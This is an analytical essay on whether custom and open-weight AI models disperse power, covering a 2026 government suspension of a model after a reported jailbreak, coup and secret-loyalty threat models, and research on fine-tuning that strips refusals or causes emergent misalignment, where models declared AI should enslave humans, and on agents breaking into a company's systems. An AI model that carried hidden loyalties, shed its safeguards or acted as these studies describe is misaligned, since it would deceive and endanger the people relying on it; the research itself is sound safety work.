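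*Plural AI* (Naam, 2026) defends the whole argument. Naam, a technologist and novelist, thinks AI resembles the printing press more than nuclear weapons. He contrasts two visions of a safe future. In the first, which he calls Singleton, safety depends on the sound design of a single, immensely powerful AI. In the second, Plural, it comes from billions of people having their own AI and keeping one another in check. He puts the burden of proof on those who prefer Singleton because, he says, their fear of runaway AI rests on thought experiments, whereas more than a century of history supports the fear of concentrated power.

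*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) made an earlier version of the case against a proposal to license the most advanced models. Howard argued that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose tool, such as a pen, a computer or an AI model, will never do harm. A regulator who insists on a guarantee must therefore keep the public away from the weights and let people use only a narrow service. People inside the company would still have the full model, which is far more powerful than the service. Anyone who seeks power will try to steal the weights, pay to train an equivalent model, or get a job at the company or the licensing board. Howard concluded that licensing would leave the strongest AI with the rich and the unscrupulous.

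In 2023, Howard put the price of training a leading model at about $100 million, which any of the world's 2,000 largest companies could afford. Frontier laboratories now spend billions, so fewer organisations can escape dependence by training their own models from scratch. Whether someone publishes the weights of a good model therefore matters more than it did then.

### Why a few controllers might stop serving everyone else

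A company can do great harm when it acquires the powers of a state. Mukunda compares AI companies to the British East India Company in a Bloomberg article, reported in Bulgarian as *AI компаниите се борят за властта на правителствата*. The East India Company collected taxes, ran courts and kept an army of about 260,000, roughly twice the size of Britain's own. It raised taxes in Bengal during a famine that killed at least a million people. Britain took over its lands and army after the Indian uprising of 1857, so a government did eventually check the company, but only after it had plundered India for a century.

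Other people could lose out even if those who controlled AI weren't cruel. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), compare advanced AI to oil. A government funded by taxes on wages has a selfish reason to pay for schools and hospitals, because healthy, educated people earn more and pay more tax. A government funded by oil can neglect its people and still collect its income. If AI did most of the valuable work, governments and companies could draw their income from data centres and lose their incentive to care for people. Thinking Machines cites this argument to explain why it would be dangerous for one group to decide AI's values.

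In *These Parchment Barriers*, Dean Ball extends the point to the use of force. Rulers have always depended on soldiers, police and officials, who could refuse to cooperate. Autonomous weapons and automated government offices might remove that check. Ball heads a team at OpenAI, though he writes in a personal capacity, and his job there gives him no obvious commercial reason to raise this concern.

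The resource curse is a tendency that good institutions can resist. Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, and it grew rich on oil without abandoning its citizens. It is harder to say whether such institutions could resist the curse if AI ran them too, and no oil state provides a precedent.

Spreading AI among many owners helps protect people against a tyrant who hoards it, but does much less to protect them if their work is no longer needed. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without anyone plotting to take it from them. Each organisation replaces people with AI because AI does the job better or more cheaply, and organisations that hold back lose out to those that don't. If a thousand firms each used their own custom model to replace most of their staff, no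 firm would have a monopoly, but the staff would still lose their bargaining power. Competition among many owners could even speed this up.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, focus on deliberate seizures of power. They identify three dangers: AI workforces loyal only to an institution's leaders, AI systems with secret loyalties, and exclusive access to capabilities that would help in a coup. Wider access directly addresses the third. One of their remedies is to empower multiple actors. Giving good AI to a parliament, a court and several rival agencies might achieve this without every firm in the country owning a model.

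It also matters who would seize power. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23%, assuming that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. Most of the risk involves a head of government, either an autocrat whose country overtakes the democracies in AI or an elected leader who joins forces with a top AI company. Company leaders acting without a government account for only about 8 percentage points, mainly because governments can see a company becoming too powerful and have the means to stop it. The percentages deserve little weight because they come from gut estimates and a simple model built on more gut estimates. The argument that governments can notice and stop such a company is more persuasive, and an episode in June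 2026 illustrates it.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5, then its most powerful public model, on 9 June 2026. Fable is a version of Mythos 5 with added safeguards that block or redirect sensitive requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Anthropic reserved Mythos for vetted government cyber-defenders and research partners.

On 12 June, Anthropic received a US Commerce Department order barring every foreign national from both models. The order used export controls, which restrict who may receive a technology, as Kahn (2026) reported. It applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026), so it switched both models off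 for everyone.

The government's letter gave no details of the threat. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it believed officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting round the model's safeguards. Anthropic had reviewed a demonstration in which the technique uncovered a few minor software flaws that were already publicly known, and it said other publicly available models could find them without a jailbreak. This is the account of a company defending its product, and the government has not published its evidence in comparable detail.

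The order harmed customers less than the drama around it suggested. *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida*, an Estonian news report from am.ee, says that running Fable sessions ended in errors and that software calling Fable through Anthropic's developer platform stopped getting answers. New sessions went to the customer's default model or to Claude Opus 4.8, which the order did not cover. Fable had been on sale for only three days, so few firms can have built much around it, but the same order a year after launch would have done far more damage.

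The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and access began to return the next day. It dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. MeriTalk, a government-technology news site, describes the commitments as stronger safeguards against cyber misuse and closer cooperation with the US government. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, wrote that officials had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, Bove (2026) reported.

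This supports the first premise up to a point. A government cut off worldwide access to a model within hours, gave little explanation, and restored it on terms it had negotiated in private. If officials can demand better cyber safeguards this way, they could also demand changes to how a model discusses an election. But the known terms concerned security, the freeze lasted under three weeks, and a government facing a truly dangerous model would want this power. The episode shows that a government can use this power effectively, but not that anyone abused it.

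### Whether a custom model would have protected the customers

If a software firm in Manchester had trained a custom model from open weights and run it on its own machines, instead of moving its coding work to Fable on 10 June, the order would not have affected its work. But the firm would probably have been using a weaker model than Fable from the start. Anthropic's ordinary customers also still had Opus 4.8 as a free fallback on the night of 12 June. Thomson Reuters' large custom model, one of the most expensive yet made, scored close to Opus 4.8 on the company's own tests, so even a custom model of that kind would have served the firm only about as well as Opus 4.8.

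A firm that rented models from two laboratories would also have kept working. The custom model would be much more valuable if the government's order covered every leading American model, because Opus 4.8 and most of its rivals would then become unavailable at the same time.

How easily a government could cut off a firm's custom model depends on where the model runs. If the firm had paid a closed provider to fine-tune a model on the provider's servers, a similar order to that provider could have cut the firm off. A firm running downloaded weights on a rented American cloud would be less exposed. The government could order the cloud company to stop serving foreigners, and the firm would then have to find other machines, but it would still have its weights. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers and their customers to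 consider whether they need controls on the nationality of AI users. An American company that offers a custom model to foreign customers might face the same question.

In all these cases, holding the weights protects the firm, and customising them matters little. An unmodified copy of a good open-weight model on an office disk would have survived the order equally well. Customisation adds protection only if the unmodified model is too poor at the firm's work to replace the customised one.

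Kanishka Narayan, Britain's minister for AI, said the suspension had affected customers in both countries and raised the subject of technological sovereignty, according to am.ee. He pointed to the government's £1.1 billion investment in AI chips. Investing in chips is sensible because a country that holds a model's weights can still depend on other countries for the chips to run it.

### Chips, clouds and base models

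Making a custom model requires chips, somewhere to run them and, in nearly every case, a base model. Control over AI can therefore stay concentrated even as the number of custom models grows. Nvidia designs most of the chips that train AI, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google together receive more than half of the world's spending on cloud infrastructure. If many firms trained their own models on those chips and clouds, they would disperse control over models but leave control over chips and cloud infrastructure as concentrated as before.

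Social Europe's *Big Tech and Populism Share a Common Enemy* (2026) argues that a small number of large firms control all the infrastructure needed to develop and deploy advanced AI, including the frontier models. This is a fair description of computing power, but it overstates the firms' control over models, since Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi and Thinking Machines' Inkling are all open-weight.

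Suppliers of chips and cloud computing are among the strongest supporters of open models. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 20 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Dell and Meta, urged the US government that month to preserve access to open-weight AI. The companies argued that restrictions would consolidate power among a few developers and hurt small businesses that rely on cheap Chinese models. They may be right, but several of them would profit from open models. When good weights are free, more firms train and run models, and those firms need chips from Nvidia, servers from Dell and cloud capacity from Microsoft. Dispersing power over models can thus increase the revenue, and perhaps the power, of the companies that supply the hardware and cloud capacity.

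Anthropic did not sign. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said the company opposed a categorical ban on open-weight models but supported restricting China's access to chips, acting against attempts to distil closed models, and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it also has money at stake. Its position on China bears on the second premise because one government can slow model-making across an entire foreign country by restricting chips, however many people there want to build models.

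Suppliers can withhold future capability more easily than they can take away what people already have. If Nvidia stopped selling chips to a firm, the firm would fall behind, but it would not lose access to its model as Fable's users did, because it could keep running the model on its current machines until they wore out. So the second premise is partly true. Wider model-making disperses control over existing AI, but chipmakers and the developers of base models still control the next generation.

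Holding a base model's weights also doesn't guarantee that the model serves its new owner. The base model's developer might give it a secret loyalty before publishing the weights, a risk that worries Davidson and colleagues, and this would be hard to detect. If the loyalty survived fine-tuning, thousands of apparently independent models could share it.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom poses the most serious challenge to the third premise. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial technologies) or grey (technologies with mixed effects). A black ball would be a technology that, by default, destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, but this may be due more to luck than to care.

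Suppose physicists in the 1930s had discovered an easy way to set off a nuclear explosion with common materials. Most people would never do it, but a few out of billions would, and banning the materials would hardly help if everyone already had them at home.

Bostrom hypothesises that at some level of technology, the devastation of civilisation becomes extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. By devastation he means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade. In the default condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing what nearly everyone condemns, the world cannot reliably solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that some would cause destruction even if doing so badly harmed them. For the easy bomb,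 Bostrom thinks the remedy would be near-perfect preventive policing, which might require continuous surveillance of everyone.

If a capable open-weight model ever resembled the easy bomb, the third premise would be false, even if most owners were decent. Much would then depend on whether defenders with AI can keep up with attackers. Naam expects defence to win in software over the long run, but expects intrusions to get worse first. In July 2026, Hugging Face used an open-weight Chinese model, GLM 5.2, to help contain a break-in by OpenAI's own agents. Nvidia cites this as evidence that defenders need open tools. The incident supports Nvidia's point about software, where one company can write a fix and copy it to millions of machines, but it is weak evidence about defence against a disease, which doctors would have to treat one patient at a time.

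Naam and Howard can reply that strong central control is also a catastrophic risk. A state that could watch everybody closely enough to stop anyone from making an easily built bomb could also prevent any opposition, perhaps permanently. Bostrom acknowledges this danger and does not claim to have shown that his hypothesis is true. Howard argues that a real ban on unauthorised AI training would require governments to monitor personal computers everywhere, because ordinary gaming computers use the same type of chip as AI training.

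Howard's reply works better against some controls than others. Training a frontier model from scratch takes huge data centres, which governments can find without searching anyone's home. Governments could also stop the release of a dangerous base model's weights by regulating the one company that developed it. Once the weights are public, though, somebody can fine-tune them for a few dollars on rented or private machines, and stopping that might well require the surveillance Howard fears. A society that wants to avoid both black balls and total surveillance therefore has a strong reason to decide carefully whether to allow a base model's release, because afterwards it may have to accept one or the other.

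Naam's rule about the burden of proof offers little help with such decisions, because both mistakes may be permanent. Nobody can take back published weights, and people under a ruler armed with advanced AI might never get rid of him. The historical record Naam cites is real, but it consists of technologies that turned out not to be black balls. One of his readers objected that diversity isn't automatically good, and asked him to imagine "a wonderful diversity of nuclear, biological, and chemical weapons".

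Naam said he would change his mind if he believed that "an AI model by itself could pose a material extinction risk". Some well-placed people already believe this. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%, according to Basu in *Is an AI-pocalypse inevitable?*. Naam would presumably want stronger evidence than an expert's judgment. But his condition also seems too narrow. A small group might still use a model that could never threaten humanity by itself to learn how to build a weapon that could. This is Bostrom's case, and it would count equally against giving everyone the weights. A model that was dangerous by itself would also be dangerous inside a laboratory, which would be a reason against building it at all.

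### Whether a few competing laboratories would be enough

Naam himself thinks competition among several closed laboratories is "substantially better" than having one, and that open weights add to the benefit. Wide model-making should therefore get credit only for what it adds beyond that competition. Basu's comparison with nuclear weapons suggests how much a few rivals might achieve. The only country to use atomic bombs in war did so while it had a monopoly, and he argues that restraint took hold after the Soviet Union and a few others acquired them. The evidence is thin, since the United States also refrained from using the bomb in the four years after 1945, when it still had a monopoly. In any case, it supports having a few holders, not having many.

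Competition already protects customers from a supplier that raises its prices or imposes its politics. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (2026) considers ChatGPT and Claude fairly interchangeable and estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are within a few months of one another. A customer who dislikes one supplier can switch to another, often in an afternoon.

However, even fewer people may control those few laboratories. In *The IPO wave will enshrine the AI gods' control over the future*, Whitehead describes how SpaceX, which now owns the AI company xAI, gives Elon Musk and other insiders shares with ten times the votes of ordinary ones. OpenAI's non-profit foundation can dismiss the directors of the business, but many of the same people sit on both boards. Rivalry also may not make the companies less ambitious. Mukunda thinks their valuations make sense only if one of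 them becomes a monopolist, so they will fight harder for power, against one another and against governments.

Competition protects customers least when a government is the threat. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all American, and a president who wanted to control the leading models would need to pressure only three companies. Thousands of copies of open weights, on machines in dozens of countries, would be much harder to control. Widespread model-making therefore adds protection that rival laboratories cannot, which is important if nonplus is right that most of the danger involves heads of government. But a government with the best models, the chips and the police could still overpower people who had only older models.

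Cotra's main worry is that the laboratories may not stay close. If AI takes over AI research and progress accelerates sharply, a short lead in time could become an enormous lead in ability. Suppose that capability, on some measure, doubles every d months. A laboratory that is L months ahead then leads by a factor of

2^(L/d).

A three-month lead is worth a factor of about 1.7 if the doubling time is four months, and a factor of 64 if the doubling time falls to half a month. For owners of open-weight models that trail by six months, the gap would grow from a factor of 2.8 to one of 4,096. These doubling times are invented for illustration, and a rival might catch up by stealing the leader's weights or copying its methods. But on this arithmetic, having many people and firms make models offers the least protection if one laboratory pulls away from all the others, which is also when competition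 among laboratories would fail.

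## What customisation does to a model's quality and safety

A downstream developer who means no harm can still end up with a worse model than the one it downloaded, because fine-tuning rarely changes only what the developer intended. Three kinds of quality matter. Task performance is how well the model does the work it was fine-tuned for. General performance is how well it does everything else. Safeguard retention is how much of the base developer's safety training the model keeps, such as refusing to help with fraud.

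These can move in different directions, as when Thomson Reuters' model improved on average but got worse at coding.

The reason is that nothing in the training procedure protects behaviour that the training set leaves out. Write L_task for the model's error on the training examples and L_other for its error on some other skill. The gradient ∇L lists how quickly an error grows as each weight increases. A training step of size η moves the weights by −η∇L_task, which changes the error on the other skill by roughly

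ΔL_other ≈ −η ∇L_other · ∇L_task.

If the two gradients point the same way, learning the task also improves the other skill. If they are at right angles, the other skill stays the same. If they point in opposite directions, each step that improves performance on the task makes the other skill somewhat worse. A developer can't tell in advance which will happen, and can't find out from the error on a narrow training set, because it keeps falling in all three cases.

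A customised model may lose its refusals unusually easily. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work which found that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer. A model will usually go on to refuse if it opens with an apology and to help if it opens by agreeing. Training on thousands of examples in which the assistant gets straight to work could therefore teach a model to open helpfully whatever the request.

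### Safeguards lost by accident

In the classic demonstration, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed OpenAI model that customers could fine-tune, and Meta's open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat. They trained each for a single pass on Alpaca and Dolly, two widely used collections of ordinary instructions and answers, then had GPT-4 judge the models' replies to harmful requests. After training on Alpaca, the share of highly harmful replies rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama. Dolly did slightly less damage. Higher learning rates (bigger steps) and smaller batches of examples generally weakened safety further, so a careless developer would probably do more damage than a careful one.

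Those two models are long out of date, but the effect has persisted. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) found that two small open-weight models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, complied with substantially more unsafe requests after fine-tuning on either Alpaca or Dolly, even though the versions of those datasets they used contained no safety-related questions. They fine-tuned with LoRA on 14,624 examples at a time, repeated each run with five random seeds (the seed fixes the chance elements of training), and tested the results on 440 unsafe requests.

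The researchers also had Llama answer the training questions itself and then fine-tuned it on its own answers. This did far less damage, and after one pass over the Dolly questions the model was slightly safer than before. So the harm seems to come mostly from new material in the data rather than from LoRA or compressing the weights. This is a problem for custom models, because firms fine-tune a model to teach it something new.

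A provider can screen a customer's data for toxic text, but this won't catch harmless examples that weaken a model's safeguards. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites several studies in which as few as 100 such examples weakened them severely.

The size of the loss is harder to measure than its direction. In the most extreme case Fraser and colleagues found, two runs that differed only in their random seed had compliance rates of 73% and 82% on unsafe requests. Refusal counts are also a poor measure of severity. One of their models "complied" with a hateful request by writing something essentially harmless, while another wrote something highly toxic, and the test scored both the same. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuned models sometimes answer safety questions incoherently,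 that automated judges are unreliable on such answers, and that the conclusion can change with the choice of test or judge. A firm that runs only one test, once, could easily get a reassuring result by chance.

### Broad misbehaviour from narrow training

When a model has lost its refusals, someone still has to ask it for something harmful. In a stranger failure called emergent misalignment, training on one narrow kind of bad example makes a model misbehave even when asked innocent questions on unrelated subjects.

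*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, Nature, 2026; preprint February 2025) describes fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and didn't mention it. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. But it also said that AI should enslave humans, and it gave dangerous advice to people who hadn't asked for it. On eight selected questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The newer GPT-4.1 reached about 50% after the same fine-tuning.

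In control experiments, models trained on secure code did not behave this way, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a class. Betley and colleagues infer that the perceived intent behind the training examples matters as well as their content. The insecure-code models still refused most requests that were openly harmful, so a firm that tests only for refusals could pass a model with this fault.

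The 20% figure overstates how widespread the bad answers were. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the original researchers had picked those eight questions because the answers were interesting, and that the rate was 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, then tested 12 open-weight models with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters. They trained each model on insecure code and, separately, on secure code, using two random seeds. Each resulting model completed 240 neutral sentences three times, and another model scored the completions. They counted a model as misaligned only if the version trained on insecure code scored significantly worse than the version trained on secure code.

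Only two of the 12 models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, failed with both seeds, and three more failed with one. The two that failed with both each have more than 200 billion parameters, which is encouraging for a firm that fine-tunes an 8-billion-parameter model. However, small size isn't a reliable defence. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 models on reckless medical advice instead of insecure code, all of them became misaligned. Their test questions were about harm and safety, so part of this result is the models repeating what they had learned.

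The data in these experiments also differs from real training data, because most of it was at least partly synthetic and nearly every example was bad. Betley and colleagues cite work by Wang and others in which at least 75% of the code examples had to be insecure before the effect appeared. A software firm that trains on its own code, with the usual scattering of mistakes, is probably well below that level, though it might not be if almost all its old code has the same flaw.

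Researchers still disagree about why the effect spreads so far. A popular explanation is that a model already contains something like a set of characters, learned from human writing, and that the easiest way to fit thousands of deceptive answers is to strengthen a malicious one. Some evidence supports this. Independently fine-tuned models develop similar internal directions associated with misbehaviour, and suppressing a direction found in one model reduces the misbehaviour in others. However, *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) points out that similar directions don't prove that the same components produce them. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity on the test questions before fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. This fits the idea that training draws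 on something already present in the base model, but *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) still describes the explanation as contested.

### Repairs and what they cost

The simplest repair is to mix examples of good refusals into the training data. Qi and colleagues added 250, 500 and 1,000 of them to the Alpaca dataset, and the share of highly harmful replies from GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 31.8% to 21.8%, 19.7% and 22.1% respectively. Adding more than the first few hundred brought no further benefit, and even the lowest rate was more than three times the original model's 5.5%. Qi and colleagues did not determine how the mixing affected task performance.

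Another approach limits how far training can move the model. The developer adds a penalty to the error that training tries to reduce:

L(θ) = L_task(θ) + β D(θ, θ₀),

where θ₀ stands for the original weights, D measures how far the new model has moved from the original, and β sets how much that distance counts. With β at zero this is ordinary fine-tuning, and with a very large β the model learns nothing. A fixed penalty restrains useful and harmful changes alike, so newer methods try to be selective. *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) proposes a penalty that adapts during training. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) builds a safety example into the training procedure, and measures general knowledge as well as safety and the target task. More developers should measure all three, since a repair that rescues refusals by making the model useless would otherwise look like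 a success.

Schreiber and Goldstein measured how much task performance is lost when training is limited to avoid misalignment. They saved copies of each model during training and looked for the last one with no detectable misalignment. In five of the seven runs where training on insecure code had caused misalignment, that copy had learned at least 90% of the task. In the other two, it had learned 75% and 87%. OpenAI's service did not let them save copies of GPT-4o during training, so they cut the learning rate to 3% of the default instead. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

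Betley and colleagues are more doubtful about stopping early. In their runs on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the model kept improving at the task after its misalignment had become measurable, so there was no obvious moment to stop. The two groups may disagree partly because they measured misalignment differently. Schreiber and Goldstein judged 720 written completions per model, while Betley and colleagues also tracked the probability that a model assigned to bad answers. That probability can rise well before the model writes a bad answer, so a copy that passes Schreiber and Goldstein's test may already be becoming misaligned. Stopping early also failed for the reckless medical advice, where no copy had learned 90% of the task and stayed aligned, presumably because the task itself was to give harmful advice.

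Some repairs hide a fault without removing it. In inoculation prompting, the developer adds an instruction asking for the bad behaviour to the training examples, so that the model learns to behave badly when told to rather than by default. Schreiber and Goldstein report that this cut misaligned answers from about 20% to 3% in one model, but that suitable prompts could bring much of the behaviour back. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a study of three repairs used in production. All three reduced misbehaviour overall but left some that appeared only in certain contexts, a few of which were harmless.

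Rao and colleagues show that retraining a misaligned model on good answers can seem to work better than it does. They trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on sound advice, then on risky advice again. Forty sound examples appeared to realign the model, and it appeared to stay aligned through the second round of risky advice. But the sound answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and the model became misaligned again in the last round. They tested only one model and mainly one dataset. Still, developers who train a model on good answers should check that it hasn't just learned to write longer ones.

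Unlike renters, owners of a model's weights can look inside the model and correct it. IBM's *A new way of debugging open-weight models* describes vLLM-Hook, a tool that records and alters a model's internal operations as it runs. In IBM's hypothetical example, a bank's custom model recommends the right product 99% of the time and a rival's similarly named product the other 1%. The bank feeds the mistakes to the tool, which identifies the connections that seem responsible and adjusts them. IBM, which sells services around its own open-weight models, gives no measurements of how often this works or what else it affects. Like fine-tuning, an adjustment can have side effects, so the bank would need to rerun its tests.

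### Specialised models against general ones

Advocates of custom models can reasonably reply that a model with a narrow job is easier to test. A general chatbot has to cope with any request, so nobody can test it properly. The owner of a model that only sorts invoices can try it on thousands of real invoices and count the mistakes. Cersosimo's small models had to answer with a single letter, and his scoring treated anything else as wrong. That makes success easy to define and failure easy for other software to catch. He recommends using such a model only on topics where its tested accuracy is good enough.

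The owner also knows the work the model is used for. An accountant will notice that a model has confused two tax years, while an AI laboratory's testers may not know that the difference matters. The owner can also freeze a version that works, whereas a supplier may change its model without notice. Some safeguards get in the way of legitimate work, and a hospital is better off without one that makes a model refuse to summarise the notes of a patient who took an overdose. If customisation weakens a model's refusals, that may not matter at all in a closed system that accepts only invoices and returns only a category, because nobody can ask it for anything else.

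The quality and safety of a customised model depend heavily on whether it can be used only for its intended task. Fine-tuning a general model to sort invoices doesn't delete its knowledge of chemistry or its ability to converse. The model is limited to invoices only if the software around it restricts its inputs and outputs. If the firm gives its staff a chat window, they will ask the model about employment law, and its high score on invoices is no evidence that those answers are right.

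In medicine, where researchers have compared specialised models with the general models they came from, specialisation has often made safety worse:

- *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese test of medical safety over several turns of conversation, compared two medical models with their Qwen3 bases. Safety scores fell from 5.60 to 4.50 for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 6.40 to 4.85 for the 32-billion-parameter one.
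- *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) found a medically fine-tuned Qwen3-8B worse than its base on every safety measure it used. When researchers changed only a patient's demographic details, the medical model gave biased judgments in 13 of 40 pairs, against 6 of 40 for the base.
- *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared several families of medical models with their bases and found no significant safety benefit overall. UltraMedical models became consistently safer, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe became less safe.

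The bias result is weaker than it looks, because with so few pairs, two equally biased models would still show a gap that large about 11% of the time. I think the mixed result for the robot attendants is the most useful of the three, because it shows that medical training doesn't have to make a model less safe. UltraMedical's developers avoided that harm, but developers who give no thought to safety are unlikely to.

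None of these studies measured whether the models do their intended work better, so they don't show that specialisation is a mistake. But they do give reason to doubt that a medical model must be safer in a hospital because it knows more medicine. On the Japanese test, many commercial general models with safety training, which clinics could rent instead, kept the highest scores throughout the conversation, while several medical models had fallen below 4 by the third turn.

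Controlled comparisons of this kind are scarcer in law and finance. Thomson Reuters' results for law are encouraging but come largely from its own tests. In testing, the company also found that editing the model's political values had damaged its legal skills, which a small law firm might never have noticed.

### What developers document and test

Many custom models end up on public sites such as Hugging Face, where other firms can download them without knowing how their makers tested them. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), which proposes a safety patch for fine-tuned models, found about 2,700 published derivatives of just four small base models and used a keyword filter to cut these to about 1,300. A language model then checked whether each remaining model's description stated the task, the training method, the dataset, and anything about safety.

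The researchers then picked models to test mostly from those with the best descriptions, so their results probably make the whole population look safer than it is. A note saying only "This model may produce harmful content" would count as addressing safety, even if nobody had run a test. A count of public models also misses those that firms keep private, like the hospital pharmacy's.

Consider a clinic that fine-tunes an open-weight model of 8 billion parameters on 5,000 past consultations, each with a doctor's summary. It wants the model to draft summaries for doctors to sign. Before using it, the clinic would have to check:

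- whether summaries leave out or invent anything that matters, such as an allergy or a dose, on notes from patients who were not in the training data;
- whether the custom model actually beats the unmodified base and a well-prompted general model on the same notes;
- how it handles messy notes, with typing errors, contradictions and old text that somebody has copied forward;
- whether a summary changes when only the patient's sex, age or ethnicity does;
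- whether it ever reveals details of patients from its training data;
- whether it still refuses harmful medical requests, if staff can type to it freely;
- how it answers harmless questions on other subjects, some of them laid out like a consultation note.

Betley and colleagues found that misaligned answers were more common when a question resembled the training examples in form. So a model could seem normal in conversation and give misaligned answers only when its input looks like the tasks it usually handles.

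The automated part of this is cheap. Running Fraser and colleagues' 440 unsafe requests five times each on both the base and the custom model produces 4,400 answers. At 500 tokens each, that is 2.2 million tokens, which a small model can generate for a few dollars. Someone still has to read a sample of the answers, because automated judges often make mistakes on fine-tuned models. The clinic should also repeat the training with several seeds, or at least test the exact copy it will use.

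The main expense is checking the summaries, because a clinician has to do it. If a clinician reads n summaries and finds no serious errors, the clinic can be 95% confident that the true rate of serious errors is below about 3/n. For 300 summaries, that is 1%. At five minutes each, reading them takes 25 hours, a significant but manageable expense for a small practice. But with an error rate just under 1%, a clinic that summarises 200 consultations a day could still produce almost two seriously wrong summaries daily, so its doctors would have to keep reading each summary before signing it.

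Finding out whether fine-tuning made the model worse takes more work. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in serious errors from 2% to 4%, the clinic would need about 1,140 summaries from each model, or some 190 hours of reading. It could use fewer if clinicians compared both models' summaries of the same notes. The clinic can reuse the test notes when it moves to a new base model, as long as it never trains on them.

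## What custom models add to the risk of misuse

The clinic in the last example wants its model to stay safe and tests it for unintended damage, but other people want a model that will help them do harm. Misuse means deliberately using an AI system to hurt others, for example by defrauding them or breaking into their computers. Someone who customises a model for that purpose is also a downstream developer.

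Most kinds of misuse are older than AI. Swindlers wrote to strangers in the name of a bank long before a chatbot could do it for them, so counting the fraudulent emails that custom models write tells us little about how much fraud those models cause. What matters is the marginal risk, the harm that a technology adds beyond what existing tools already allow:

marginal risk = expected harm with the technology − expected harm without it.

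How much a custom model adds to the risk of misuse depends on what people would use instead. Suppose a scammer fine-tunes an open-weight model to write in the style of a particular bank. The model saves him weeks compared with writing every email by hand, but it may save him very little compared with using a closed chatbot, which will also draft a polite reminder about an unpaid bill. People who disagree about the dangers of open models are often comparing them with different alternatives.

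Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned the idea into a test with six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Establish how much of this harm already happens without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the harm, given those defences.
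5. Ask how easily people could defend against whatever is added.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. Those six therefore could not show by themselves that open models increased the risk, though the risks they described may still have been real. The test's designers acknowledge that it doesn't weigh the added harm against the benefits of releasing a model, and that it can't cover dangers nobody has thought of.

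### What holding the weights changes

Someone who holds a model's weights can remove its safeguards, usually at little cost. A customer who fine-tunes a closed model on the provider's servers can also weaken its refusals, sometimes by accident. But the provider still sees the requests and can filter the answers or close the account.

Where an open-weight model runs determines how much others can see of its use. If it runs on the owner's computer, nobody else sees how it is used. If it runs on a general cloud service, the base developer doesn't see what the customer does with the rented machines. A specialist model-hosting business at least knows which model each customer is running, and Kapoor and colleagues suggest that base developers could work with such hosts on monitoring. The swindler would presumably use his own computer if it was powerful enough.

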